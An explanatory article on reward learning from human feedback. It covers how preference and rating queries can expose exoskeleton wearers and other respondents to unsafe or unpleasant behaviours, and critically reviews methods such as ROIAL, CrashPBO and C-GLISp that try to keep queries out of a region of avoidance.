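# Keeping questions to people out of unsafe regions when learning reward functions

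## What is reward learning from human feedback, and how can a question harm the person asked?

Reward learning from human feedback is a family of methods for learning what people want from a machine by asking them questions. A program uses the answers to estimate a reward function (called a utility function in some papers), which scores behaviour by how good it is for the person. The machine then uses the scores to choose what to do. Researchers have applied the idea to language models, robot arms, simulated cars and exoskeletons (wearable frames with motors that move or support the limbs).

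The respondent is the person who answers, who may be a wearer, patient, passenger, observer or rater. Each question, or query, is about one or more behaviours, for instance "which of these two gaits do you prefer?" Respondents often have to experience the behaviours before they can answer. Someone comparing two exoskeleton gaits has to walk in both, and one may be frightening or painful. The exposure is what the respondent has to undergo, watch or read in order to answer. A system that chooses questions only for the information they provide does not take exposure into account.

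### Why ask people at all?

One task in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) is for a robot to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. The robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person. These goals are easy to list but harder to weigh against each other, for example when deciding how many centimetres of clearance make up for a degree of tilt. Using a single measurement instead doesn't always help. For an exoskeleton, the obvious measurement is the energy the wearer burns, but *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that comfort, balance, fatigue and exertion all shape the experience of walking, and no single physiological measure captures them.

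People could demonstrate the right behaviour instead, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains that their demonstrations are often poor because robots with many joints are hard to steer and human attention is limited. Even a competent demonstration can mislead. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Demonstrating is also more physically demanding. Twelve people who answered Merker and colleagues' comparison questions rated the physical demand at 3.8 on a standard workload questionnaire, while twelve others who had guided a robot arm by hand rated it at 31.7. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

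Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) observe in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* that people watching a robot can readily tell whether it behaves as they want, even when they could not suggest better settings for it.

### From answers to a map of the reward

The system starts with a broad guess about the reward function, then repeatedly chooses a query, collects the answer and updates the guess. It updates by Bayes' rule, making each candidate reward function more or less probable according to how well it predicted the answer. In the study by Merker and colleagues, the program recomputed its estimate after every response, and each participant answered 80 queries, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions.

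The two kinds of answer that matter most here are preferences, which rank one behaviour above another, and ordinal labels, which put a single behaviour into an ordered category. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020), a study of exoskeleton walking, used four labels: very bad, bad, neutral and good. A label from four categories can carry two bits of information, while a preference between two options carries at most one. But a preference can separate two gaits that would both be labelled "good".

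People don't answer with perfect consistency, so the model needs a rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability. Li and colleagues use the logistic function:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)) / c))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two behaviours, and c measures how noisy the respondent's answers are. If R(A) exceeds R(B) by 1 and c is 1, the probability of preferring A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, so the respondent will name the worse option about one time in four. The probability of preferring A rises to 95% with a gap of 3 and is 50% with no gap. Several of the other papers, including Menn and colleagues', replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same shape.

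This formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so two gaits with rewards of 10 and 9 produce the same preferences as two with rewards of −9 and −10. A respondent can reliably rank two unbearable gaits, but the ranking alone won't show that both were unbearable. An ordinal label can show this, because it places a behaviour relative to fixed thresholds on the reward scale.

The model must also cover behaviours that nobody has tried, because there are too many to test. Li and colleagues described each gait by its step length (ten possible values), its step duration (seven), and the maximum roll and pitch of the pelvis (five each), which makes 1,750 possible gaits. Each of the three subjects, none of them disabled, walked in 30 of these gaits and gave the answers used to build a personal map.

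The usual tool for filling in the rest is a Gaussian process. For every behaviour, tried or untried, it gives a mean, the current estimate of the reward, and a standard deviation, the uncertainty about that estimate. Once answers have come in, these are called the posterior mean and standard deviation. A Gaussian process assumes that similar behaviours have similar rewards. In the simulations in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026), if two settings differ in one parameter by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, their rewards have a correlation of about 0.61 before any answers arrive. For settings at opposite ends of the scale, the correlation is about 0.004. An answer about one setting therefore changes the estimates for nearby settings but leaves those at the far end of the range almost as uncertain as before.

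### How the best question becomes an unpleasant one

Human answers are slow and expensive, so most of these systems use active learning, choosing at each step the query from which they expect to learn most. How they measure expected learning matters. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, imagine a robot that needs to learn how fast to reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally plausible. Under an older criterion, which favours queries that eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, the robot splits the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can perceive. Even a query that shows the same movement twice satisfies this criterion.

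Their remedy is information gain, which is the system's uncertainty about what the respondent will say minus the uncertainty the respondent would have when answering. If every hypothesis predicts a coin toss, both terms are one bit and the information gain is zero. If half the hypotheses predict a confident "A" and the other half a confident "B", the gain is a full bit. A good query is therefore one that the respondent finds easy to answer but whose answer the system cannot predict.

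An "easy" question here is one that is easy to answer, even if it is unpleasant to experience. An easy version of the plate question would compare a very slow reach with a very fast one. A person standing at the table could answer it without trouble, but the fast reach might well make them step back first.

A small calculation shows how strongly the formula can favor harmful questions. Suppose a familiar gait has a reward of 0 and the respondent's noise c is 1. If the model considers an untried gait equally likely to be slightly better or slightly worse, with a reward of 0.5 or −0.5, comparing the two gaits yields about 0.04 bits. If the untried gait is instead equally likely to be excellent or dreadful, at 4 or −4, the comparison yields about 0.87 bits, some twenty times as much, but half the time it puts the wearer into a dreadful gait. The formula has no term for the wearer's discomfort.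 Bıyık and colleagues attach a cost to each question to decide when to stop asking, and they let the cost vary between questions, so a designer could in principle assign a higher cost to an unpleasant one, though their own example of a cost is the respondent's time.

How often this happens depends on what the system is for. Li and colleagues distinguish optimisation, which looks for one user's best gait, from understanding, which maps the whole reward function. Optimisation can concentrate on gaits that already look good, but understanding requires trying gaits from the whole range, and with several parameters most of those are extreme in at least one. In their experiment, 1,390 of the 1,750 gaits have at least one parameter at the end of its range. Such a gait need not be dangerous, since the designers choose the range. But all three subjects strongly disliked gaits at the lower limits of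 pelvis roll and pitch. They disagreed about step length and duration, so one person's dislikes are only a partial guide to another's.

Li and colleagues set out to solve this problem. They write that exploring the entire space may repeatedly expose users to gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable. They call these gaits the region of avoidance and everything outside it the region of interest, where they aim to learn the reward accurately.

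Menn and colleagues note that standard preference-based optimisation can also be unsafe, because it treats a failed trial like any other and so may repeatedly return to risky settings.

### What the respondent is exposed to

The same query can cost the respondent very different things, depending on how the system presents it.

People are most directly exposed to a behaviour when they undergo it, and exoskeleton wearers are the clearest case. Baek and colleagues even count their feedback budget in exposures, where one exposure means trying one assistance setting under one condition. They re-analysed data from nine healthy adults to see how much a model could learn from five exposures per condition if it shared information between similar walking speeds or loads. They estimate that this budget was about 37% lower for ankle assistance, and 17% lower for elbow assistance, than a model would have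 needed to do as well without sharing. Fewer exposures are not necessarily milder, but reducing their number still helps because even harmless settings tire people. Liu and colleagues, who tune six parameters of a hip exoskeleton over 20 rounds with two settings to compare in each, warn that prolonged interaction brings fatigue and discomfort.

A respondent may instead stand near a robot that performs the behaviour, as in studies of robots that hand objects to people and in the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, where people compared shots by a robot arm playing a kind of mini-golf. Nothing is meant to act on the respondent's body. Whether something might do so by accident depends on the distance, the speed and what the robot is holding.

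Watching a recording or a simulation removes the physical danger. The twelve participants in Merker and colleagues' study judged simulated movements of the arm with the coffee, so a bad trajectory could not spill coffee on anyone. Hypothetical queries go further by asking about behaviour that a model generated and no machine carried out. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people judge whether such generated episodes are safe. The drawback of watching is that a viewer has to imagine what a wearer would feel.

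When people rate the output of language models and image generators, the content itself can harm them. A video of a robot dropping a knife only depicts a danger, but someone rating a page of abuse has been exposed to all of it by the time they finish. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper on reward models for robots, that bad examples for language models, including toxic language, are abundant and easy to generate. That is convenient for training, but it also means that nothing physical limits how much of this material a system can show its raters.

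### Whose harm?

Harm to the respondent is easy to confuse with other things researchers want to avoid, such as damage to equipment. Menn and colleagues tuned a quadcopter that performs backflips, a swinging pendulum and a small balancing robot. Failed trials on these machines lead to resets and wear rather than human pain. Users could report a "crash", defined as any unwanted behaviour that leaves the system recoverable, including a technically successful trial that the user strongly disliked. A falling crash count in such a study may therefore mean fewer broken rotors, fewer unhappy users or both, and is weak evidence about human safety unless one knows which.

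The other kind of harm is done later by the finished system, possibly to somebody who never answered a question. Tian and colleagues compared three reward models for robots with human evaluations of real robot behaviour and found that the models systematically gave high scores to behaviour that people rejected, including unsafe contact. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. They consider it extremely hard to correct a model's false approvals using good examples alone, because those examples leave out the bad behaviour that the model wrongly approves. The interests of respondents and later users can therefore conflict, since sparing respondents every unpleasant query could create the same shortage.

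Merker and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their user study. Letting a real robot execute arbitrary movements is unsafe, but if a filter limits it to acceptable movements, a reward model trained on those overrates unacceptable ones. They moved the queries into simulation, which is reasonable for a task with a mug of coffee but much less obviously so for a gait that a person has to feel. A system needs to know where the unsafe region is to keep its questions out of it, and the direct way to find out is to ask someone the very questions it is trying to avoid.

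## How can a system learn from people's ratings which region to avoid?

ROIAL ("region of interest active learning"), an algorithm that Li and colleagues published in 2020, asks people to rate some gaits from the region to avoid, but tries to keep these few. The wearer of an exoskeleton walks in a gait and rates it. A very low rating lowers the program's estimate for that gait and similar ones, and once the estimates are low enough, the program stops proposing gaits from that part of the range. The wearer has to try some bad gaits early on so that the program can propose fewer of them later.

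Li and colleagues define the program's error as the total gap between the true and estimated reward over the region of interest alone. Large mistakes inside the region of avoidance don't add to this error, so the program needs to learn which gaits to avoid but not how bad they are.

### From labels to a boundary

The program puts all gaits on one reward scale and divides the scale into four labels at three fixed thresholds, b₁, b₂ and b₃. A gait with a reward below b₁ is "very bad", one between b₁ and b₂ is "bad", and so on up the scale. The region of avoidance is everything below b₁. A designer who wants a wider margin can include "bad" gaits too.

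People label inconsistently, so the model gives each label a probability:

P(label y) = g((b_y − R) / c) − g((b_(y−1) − R) / c)

Here R is the gait's reward, g is the logistic function from the preference formula, and c measures the noise in the labels. The lowest and highest categories have no outer edge, so b₀ is minus infinity and b₄ is plus infinity. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, the noise is 0.5, and a gait has a true reward of −0.3, just inside the region of avoidance. The wearer will call it "very bad" with a probability of about 65% and otherwise choose a milder label. For a gait at −2, far inside the region, the probability of "very bad" is 98%.

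Li and colleagues expect labels to be noisier than preferences because a wearer has to remember every gait so far to label consistently, while a preference compares only the current gait with the previous one. Preferences alone cannot locate the threshold, but they help once a label has. If a wearer has called one gait very bad and dislikes the next one even more, the next one is probably below the threshold too.

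After each trial, the program updates its estimates from both kinds of answer. The exact result is awkward to work with, so the program approximates it with a normal distribution centered on the most probable set of rewards (the Laplace approximation). Li and colleagues fix the thresholds and noise levels in advance. A program could estimate these values during the session, but Li and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation.

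Even with the shortcut, updating the whole map after every trial is slow, so in each round the program draws a random subset of gaits and computes the posterior only for those. An earlier method saved computing time by searching along single lines through parts of the range with high estimated rewards. That works for finding the best gait but would leave much of the map blank. In simulations, random subsets of as few as five gaits did nearly as well as the full set. Random sampling doesn't improve safety, because it is as likely to pick a very bad gait as any other, so the program relies on the exclusion rule to remove those gaits.

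### The exclusion rule

From the random subset, the program keeps a gait as a possible next trial only if

mean + λ × standard deviation > b₁

The caution parameter, λ, is the number of standard deviations that the program adds to the estimated reward before comparing it with the threshold. Uncertainty about a gait's reward makes the gait more likely to reach the threshold if λ is positive and less likely if λ is negative. A lower λ therefore makes the system more cautious.

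Suppose the lowest threshold is 0 and the subset contains four gaits. The last column gives the model's probability that each gait is in the region of avoidance.

| Gait | Mean | Standard deviation | λ = 0.45 | λ = −0.45 | λ = −2 | Chance of "very bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.69, keep | 0.51, keep | 0.20, keep | 0.1% |
| B | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13, keep | −0.33, drop | −1.10, drop | 58% |
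| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33, keep | −0.13, drop | −0.90, drop | 42% |
| D | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.47, drop | −0.74, drop | −1.20, drop | 98% |

The program keeps B at λ = 0.45 even though it estimates that B is very bad, and it drops C at λ = −0.45 even though it estimates that C is acceptable. Lowering λ to −2 doesn't change which of the four it keeps, because A is both good and familiar.

Since the posterior is approximately normal, each value of λ sets a limit on the risk the program accepts. A gait stays in if its chance of being very bad is below 67% at λ = 0.45, below 50% at λ = 0, below 33% at λ = −0.45 and below about 2% at λ = −2. These limits hold only if the model's uncertainty is realistic, but they suggest that a value like 0.45 is permissive, since it lets through a gait that is, by the model's estimate, almost twice as likely to be very bad as not.

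The choice of λ also determines whether the program keeps unfamiliar gaits. Suppose the model gives a gait unlike any tried so far a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 0, the program keeps every such gait if λ = 0.45 and drops them all if λ = −0.45. With the cautious setting of −0.45, it can then only work outwards from gaits that people have labelled good. If the designer sets the threshold at −0.5 instead, the same unfamiliar gaits pass even with λ = −0.45, so one cannot judge λ without knowing the threshold and the model's starting assumptions.

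One bad label can exclude similar gaits that the wearer has never tried. Suppose the wearer labels one of these unfamiliar gaits "very bad", and its estimated reward falls to −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A similar gait, whose reward has a correlation of 0.61 with the first, now has a mean of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.87. At λ = 0.45, the mean plus λ times the standard deviation is −0.16, so the program excludes this gait too. A less similar gait, with a correlation of 0.3, has a mean of −0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.97. Its sum is 0.17, so the program keeps it. The program repeats the calculation every round, so good labels for similar gaits can bring an excluded gait back, but the wearer can't try or label that gait while it is excluded.

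None of this protects the wearer in the first trial, because the program picks the first gait at random from the whole range. The next few trials are not much safer. In Li and colleagues' simulation of a one-parameter reward function with λ = 0.5, the program sampled widely at first, including in the region of avoidance, but had stopped sampling there by the 20th trial.

### Choosing among the gaits that remain

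The program picks the passing gait with the greatest information gain. Each new gait the wearer walks in yields two answers, a label for that gait and a preference between it and the previous one, and the program counts the information from both. Planning the best sequence of trials in advance is computationally intractable, so the program looks only for the best next trial.

In the example above, suppose that the only open question is whether each gait is very bad, and that the wearer's labels are always correct. Trying B or C would then yield about 0.98 bits each, while trying A would yield about 0.01 bits, because the answer is almost certain. With λ = 0.45 the program would pass over A and choose B or C, either of which has roughly an even chance of being very bad. It would not favor C over B, even though C is safer, because both yield about the same amount of information. The full algorithm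 also takes the other thresholds and the preference into account, so a safe gait can still be informative about whether it is neutral or good. But gaits near the lowest threshold still yield a lot of information, and only the exclusion rule prevents the program from trying them.

If λ is set very cautiously, all the candidates in a round may fail the test. The published pseudocode has no fallback for that case, so a designer would have to add one, such as drawing a new subset or repeating a gait the wearer has already accepted.

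### Why accept any bad trials?

Safe exploration methods treat an unsafe trial as a catastrophe and try only options that look safe even on a pessimistic estimate. Li and colleagues consider this too conservative for their purpose, where an occasional bad trial is tolerable.

Whether they are right depends on what a bad trial involves. In their study, a "very bad" gait is one that feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it. All the gaits came from an optimisation method that generates dynamically stable walking without crutches, so the designers could reasonably expect a bad trial to cause fright or discomfort rather than a fall. The same tolerance wouldn't be justified if the range included gaits that could injure someone, because with λ = 0.45 and a random first trial, the system would eventually try one.

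The labels also record how safe a gait felt, which can differ from how safe it was. If a gait strains a joint without causing any discomfort at the time, the wearer may well call it "good", and the program will then treat it and its neighbours as part of the region of interest.

### What happened in simulation

To test the rule, Li and colleagues created 50 three-parameter reward functions, each on a grid of 8,000 points, and simulated a respondent's answers with five label categories. The program drew 500 candidates in each round. With lower values of λ, it tried fewer points in the region of avoidance. With higher values, it needed more trials before it began to avoid a bad area, because the estimates there, plus the added margin, first had to fall below the threshold.

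This restraint didn't make the map less accurate. At λ = −0.45, the program predicted preferences within the region of interest about as well as it did with no restriction, and it predicted labels there slightly better. Li and colleagues report on their project page that prediction errors were similar for all the values of λ they tried. The restriction probably did no harm because an unrestricted program uses some of its trials in the region of avoidance, where accuracy doesn't matter.

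At λ = −0.45, most label predictions were correct or one category off, and they improved between the 80th and 240th trials. Noise slowed learning. The noise tests used label noise of 0.1 to 0.3 and preference noise of 0.02 to 0.06, consistent with the view that labels are less reliable than preferences.

I would not read too much into the accuracy result for people, however strong it is for simulations.

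The artificial reward functions came from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that the program uses, so similar points did have similar rewards. A wearer's comfort may change more abruptly, for example where a longer step starts to pull them off balance, and the program could not then predict the change from good labels for slightly shorter steps. The simulations also ran for at least 240 trials, eight times as many as each wearer's training phase in the later experiment.

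### Three people in an exoskeleton

The human trial used Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints. The company Wandercraft designed it to restore walking to people with motor complete paraplegia, who cannot move their legs voluntarily. Of the three non-disabled subjects, one had a lot of experience with exoskeletons, one had somewhat less, and one had never used the device.

Li and colleagues chose the four parameters that define the 1,750 gaits partly because of an earlier experiment, in which six non-disabled people mostly suggested improvements to step length, step duration and roll. The researchers added pitch to study how it relates to roll.

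Each subject walked in 40 gaits, 30 for training and 10 for validation, without knowing when the validation began. They labelled every gait and could also say whether they preferred it to the previous one. Li and colleagues described the four labels to them roughly as follows:

- Very bad: the user feels unsafe or uncomfortable, to the point of never wanting to repeat the gait.
- Bad: the user dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
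- Neutral: the user neither likes nor dislikes the gait and would be willing to try it again.
- Good: the user likes the gait and would be willing to keep walking in it for a long time.

These descriptions leave a gap at the most important boundary, the one between "very bad" and "bad". A gait that is uncomfortable but that the wearer would be willing to repeat is too mild for "very bad" and too unpleasant for "bad". Wearers could label such a gait differently, which would change where the program places the edge of the region of avoidance. More categories might have helped, but Li and colleagues kept the number at four because extra categories burden the user and make the labels less reliable.

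They report λ = 0.45 for this trial, which is the permissive sign. The simulations of accuracy and noise used −0.45, so a minus sign may be missing. Bıyık's thesis also prints the positive value, but it reuses much of the paper's wording, so this is weak confirmation. If the value is correct, the reassuring accuracy results come from a stricter setting than the wearers had. Thirty trials also cover less than 2% of the gaits, so the model must have remained uncertain about much of the range, and a positive λ tends to keep uncertain gaits among those that can be tried.

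For validation, the program chose at least two gaits predicted to be "bad", two "neutral" and two "good", plus four at random. It left out every gait predicted to be "very bad", to spare the subjects. Most of the subjects' labels were within one category of the prediction.

That is a modest result. If the subjects had assigned the four labels at random, and the predictions had been spread evenly over the three categories in use, about two-thirds of the predictions would still have been within one category. This measure also counts it as a near miss when the program predicts "bad" for a gait that the wearer finds "very bad" and never wants to repeat, which is the error the method is meant to prevent.

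Leaving out the gaits predicted to be worst was considerate, but some of them may have been comfortable. Because nobody walked in them, the trial could not measure how many were wrongly excluded.

Li and colleagues also don't say in the text how many of the 90 training gaits the subjects rated "very bad". That number would be the most useful one for judging their conclusion that the method can map preferences while avoiding gaits that feel unsafe or uncomfortable. They also had no one walk with the exclusion rule switched off for comparison. The trial is better evidence that a program can learn a rough map of one person's preferences from 30 gaits than that the rule spared anyone a bad experience.

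The maps differed between people. The researchers ranked the parameters by permutation importance, which measures how much a model's predictions worsen when one parameter's values are shuffled. Pelvis roll and step duration scored highest for the two experienced users, at 0.33 and 0.30 for one and 0.38 and 0.36 for the other. For the newcomer, pelvis pitch scored highest at 0.45, and no other parameter exceeded 0.23. Experience may explain the difference, but with only three subjects, it could just as well reflect individual variation. Either way, the difference is a reason to learn the region of avoidance separately for each wearer.

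Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require larger experiments and subjects with motor complete paraplegia. Labels from those users may work differently, because some people with paraplegia have little or no feeling in their legs and could not report a painful strap or an overextended knee as a non-disabled tester would. The researchers also suspect that prior experience and the order of the gaits influence the labels. If so, the earliest labels, which first shape the boundary, may be among the least reliable, because a newcomer has little to compare each gait against.

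### From gaits to robot trajectories

In the 2022 thesis, Bıyık, who co-wrote the ROIAL paper, extends the idea from gaits to robot trajectories in general. A trajectory is the full sequence of a robot's states and actions.

The extension describes each trajectory with a few features, such as a car's average speed and its smallest distance from another car. The reward depends only on these features, so trajectories with similar features have similar estimated rewards. If a passenger labels a ride "very bad" because the car came too close to another, the program lowers its reward estimate for other rides with similarly small gaps, wherever on the road they occur. The exclusion rule is unchanged, except that the thesis writes ε for λ.

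The choice of features therefore affects safety. If the list leaves out the distance to cyclists, a frightening pass and a comfortable one can have identical features. The program would treat them as one behaviour with inconsistent ratings, and no value of λ could exclude one without the other. Adding features only partly solves this, because Bıyık assumes a small number of them to keep the computation manageable.

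A more permissive λ is easier to justify when respondents only watch the trajectories. Bıyık presents the same simulations and the same three exoskeleton wearers as evidence for the rule. The case for using the rule on cars and robot arms therefore depends on the mathematics also applying to them.

### Later tools and exoskeleton studies

*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a software toolbox that includes ROIAL alongside earlier algorithms that search for one person's best gait. Those algorithms use Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward function from the posterior and tries the gait that would be best under it. In simulation, Thompson sampling concentrated its trials on gaits with high rewards, while ROIAL spread them more evenly and still avoided gaits with low rewards. If a designer needs only one good gait, the search itself may therefore help avoid bad ones,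 although the early draws can be very inaccurate.

The toolbox also collects more information from each gait a wearer tries. The wearer can compare a new gait with several earlier ones from memory, without walking in them again, and can suggest changes. In 50 simulations per condition, each additional type of feedback improved the learning. But suggestions can be mistaken. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds it uncomfortable. They recommend treating suggestions as noisier than preferences, and labels as noisier still. The boundary of the region of avoidance therefore depends most on labels, the least reliable of the three.

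A value of λ may not carry over from one paper to the other, because the toolbox paper prints the exclusion rule with its symbol for covariance where the original has the standard deviation. If a program used the variance, the same λ would move the estimate for a gait with a standard deviation of 0.5 half as far, since the variance would be 0.25. The group has since applied a version of the rule to a four-legged robot as well.

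Recent exoskeleton research has put more effort into reducing the number of trials. The survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) presents the challenge as reaching a solution with limited interaction. For example, Liu and colleagues used only preferences in their hip exoskeleton study and report a validation accuracy of 90.7% after 20 rounds.

Like ROIAL's exclusion rule, their selection rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the estimated reward. But the program picks the setting with the highest sum rather than excluding settings below a threshold. In each round, it uses a larger multiple to choose one setting, to explore, and a smaller multiple to choose the other, to stay closer to what the wearer already seems to like. It also draws its candidates increasingly from areas with high estimated rewards. This should steer it away from disliked settings as the session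 goes on, and fewer rounds mean fewer chances of a bad one. But the program cannot learn from preferences alone that the wearer would never want to repeat either setting in a pair.

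## How else can people mark what they never want repeated?

Ordinal labels let people mark unbearable trials, but a single button for trials that should never happen again is simpler. CrashPBO, a method by Menn and colleagues, adds such a button to preference-based optimisation. The respondent compares two trials as usual and can also flag either or both as a crash. People can flag a trial just because they strongly dislike it, so nobody has to define a crash beforehand.

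### Turning one flag into many comparisons

CrashPBO has no separate model of crashes. The program keeps one list of acceptable trials and one of crashed trials, and it adds artificial comparisons to the data so that every crashed trial loses to every acceptable one. Suppose a respondent tries six settings:

| Trial | Verdict | Comparisons the program adds | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acceptable | None | 0 |
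| 2 | Acceptable | None | 0 |
| 3 | Crash | 3 loses to 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Acceptable | 4 beats 3 | 3 |
| 5 | Crash | 5 loses to 1, 2 and 4 | 6 |
| 6 | Acceptable | 6 beats 3 and 5 | 8 |

Four acceptable and two crashed trials always give 4 × 2 = 8 comparisons between an acceptable trial and a crashed one, whatever their order. The data also include the respondent's preferences between acceptable trials. They don't include a comparison between the two crashes, trials 3 and 5, so the program never learns which was worse.

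The additions matter because an ordinary comparison gives little information about a crash. If the respondent compares each new trial with the best one so far, a crash loses one comparison, but so does a good trial that is second best. With the flag, the crash also ranks below the worst acceptable trial.

The program fits a Gaussian process to the real and artificial comparisons together, using the cumulative normal version of the preference formula:

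P(A preferred to B) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the noise in the respondent's judgement of a single trial. Suppose the four acceptable trials have equal rewards. If a crashed trial had the same reward, it would have a 50% chance of losing to each of them and about a 6% chance of losing to all four. If its reward were 2σ lower, those chances would be 92% and 72%. The flag is therefore more than 11 times as probable if the reward is lower, so it reduces the estimated reward for the crashed trial and for similar settings.

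The respondent pressed the button once, but the program counts four separate observations and adds another with each new acceptable trial. An accidental press, or one made after a trial that failed through bad luck, gains weight in the same way. In one of the pendulum tests described below, the same starting settings failed in one run and succeeded in another. Menn and colleagues describe their respondents as consistent and leave the effect of less reliable feedback to future work.

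The program next tries the setting that gives the highest expected reward for the better of the two options. Flags make it less likely to choose settings near a crash, but CrashPBO has no cut-off like ROIAL's, so the program can still try an uncertain setting there. Menn and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee safety.

The method also needs at least one acceptable trial in the first comparison, so that the crashes can be ranked below something. For the quadcopter, the researchers took a starting point from earlier experiments. For the pendulum, they drew settings at random until one worked, which took two draws. With an exoskeleton, that random search would expose the wearer to bad trials.

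### How many crashes the flags prevented

Menn and colleagues first tested CrashPBO on mathematical functions with simulated answers. They used four standard test functions and 80 random ones, with one to eight parameters, and ran each from 20 starting points for ten trials per parameter. They counted roughly the worst half of each range as crashes, so random settings would crash about half the time. The table gives average crashes per trial and normalised final performance, with the standard method first and CrashPBO second.

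| Other trial in the pair | Crashes per trial | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| Previous trial | 0.34 → 0.17 | 0.83 → 0.84 |
| Another new trial | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.83 → 0.85 |

The reported 63% reduction comes from the first row, where the standard method crashed often. Without flags, a designer who cared about crashes would choose two new trials each time, which gave 0.18 crashes per trial. The best version of CrashPBO lowers that rate by about 39%. The performance gains are small compared with the reported spread of about 0.11 to 0.13, but the flags at least did not make the results worse. One trial in nine still ended in a crash, which is easier to accept when the trials involve a small drone than when they involve a person.

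Menn and colleagues also compared CrashPBO with SafeOpt, a safe exploration method that had the advantage of receiving noisy numerical scores instead of preferences. On the random functions, where the statistical model's settings were correct, SafeOpt crashed rarely but explored so little that it did no better than random search. On the standard functions, the settings did not match, and the researchers had to choose SafeOpt's by rule of thumb. SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO on these functions and sometimes got stuck in the region where it had started. Better settings might have improved its results, but someone tuning a new machine would have the same trouble finding them.

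### Tests on three machines

Three members of the laboratory each tuned a small quadcopter's backflip over 15 trials by adjusting how long it climbed and how long it took to recover. They all started from the same settings, but one ended up preferring a small flip, another a round one and the third a fast one. Each had two or three crashes, mostly near the edges of the range of settings. The median trial took 75 seconds with a crash and 25 without, so fewer crashes meant a shorter session. Menn and colleagues credit the flags with preventing repeated trials in bad regions, but nobody tuned the backflip without flags for comparison.

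The pendulum test did compare CrashPBO with the standard method and with random settings. A motor had to swing a pendulum upright, and each method had 20 trials to tune three parameters. Without added weight, the pendulum failed to swing up 4 times with CrashPBO, 8 times with the standard method and 9 times with random settings. With a 5-gram weight attached, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. The methods ranked in the same order both times, but each count comes from a single run. If two methods were equally good and their trials independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 4 against 8 about 30% of the time.

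In the test without the weight, the respondent flagged the four failures and four other trials where the swing was too aggressive, so the count of failures understates how many trials were flagged. The other two methods have no matching count of aggressive swings, but recordings of the motion show that the arm reached extreme angles less often with CrashPBO.

In the third test, the respondent steered the Mini Wheelbot, a self-balancing unicycle robot, with a joystick and could end a run at any time. The program tuned four parameters. The respondent flagged four of 20 trials around a figure of eight for unstable motion, and three of 20 trials on a ramp because the robot turned too slowly. The program treats slow turning, which is annoying but hardly dangerous, the same as a fall. The respondent could repeat the best run because it was hard to remember, and only 15 of the 20 trials in each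 task led to a decision.

### A separate model of what is acceptable

*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) replaces the single flag with two yes-or-no questions. After each trial, the respondent says whether it was feasible and whether it was satisfactory, in addition to whether it was better than the best so far. A controller might be infeasible because it makes a car unstable or takes too long to compute its next command, while an unsatisfactory controller works but not well enough.

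The program learns a separate function for each yes-or-no question. To predict the answer for an untried setting, it averages the earlier answers and gives much more weight to nearby trials. If there have been only two trials, one feasible and one not, a setting halfway between them has a predicted probability of 50%. The program then tries the setting with the lowest score:

score = estimated cost − δ_E × novelty + δ_G × (1 − P(feasible)) + δ_S × (1 − P(satisfactory))

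Estimated cost is the learned reward with its sign reversed, novelty is higher far from earlier trials, and the three δ values are weights. In tests that used both penalties, Zhu and colleagues set the default for infeasible settings at twice the default for unsatisfactory ones. They also reduce a penalty when the predictions behind it are unreliable. The program measures reliability by hiding each answer in turn and predicting it from the rest, and a typical error of 0.4 cuts the penalty to 60% of its default. This keeps poor predictions from ruling out good settings, but it weakens the protection when predictions are least reliable. None of this applies during the first fifth or quarter of the trials, which test settings spread across the whole range.

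Separate functions let the program represent a setting that performs very well and is still unacceptable, such as a controller that drives smoothly in simulation but is too slow for a real car. CrashPBO has only one reward function, so it has to give such a setting a low reward, which also lowers its estimates for acceptable settings nearby. However, CrashPBO doesn't require anyone to choose penalty weights.

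Zhu and colleagues ran three artificial benchmarks 100 times each with simulated answers. C-GLISp finished with a feasible setting in 100, 96 and 96 runs, compared with 100, 66 and 82 for GLISp, the earlier version that uses only preferences. In the second benchmark, which had a complicated feasible region, C-GLISp's extra caution kept it from coming within 5% of the best possible value in any run, while GLISp did so in 28. These figures cover only the setting each program chose at the end, so they are of little use for estimating how many bad trials a respondent would have gone through on the way.

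The only human judge was the first author, who tuned five parameters of a controller for a simulated car that had to keep its lane and overtake a slower vehicle. She judged the drives from plots of position, speed and steering. After 50 simulated drives and 49 comparisons, she had a controller that was feasible and satisfactory by her own criteria. The paper gives no count of the infeasible drives.

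### Giving a reason

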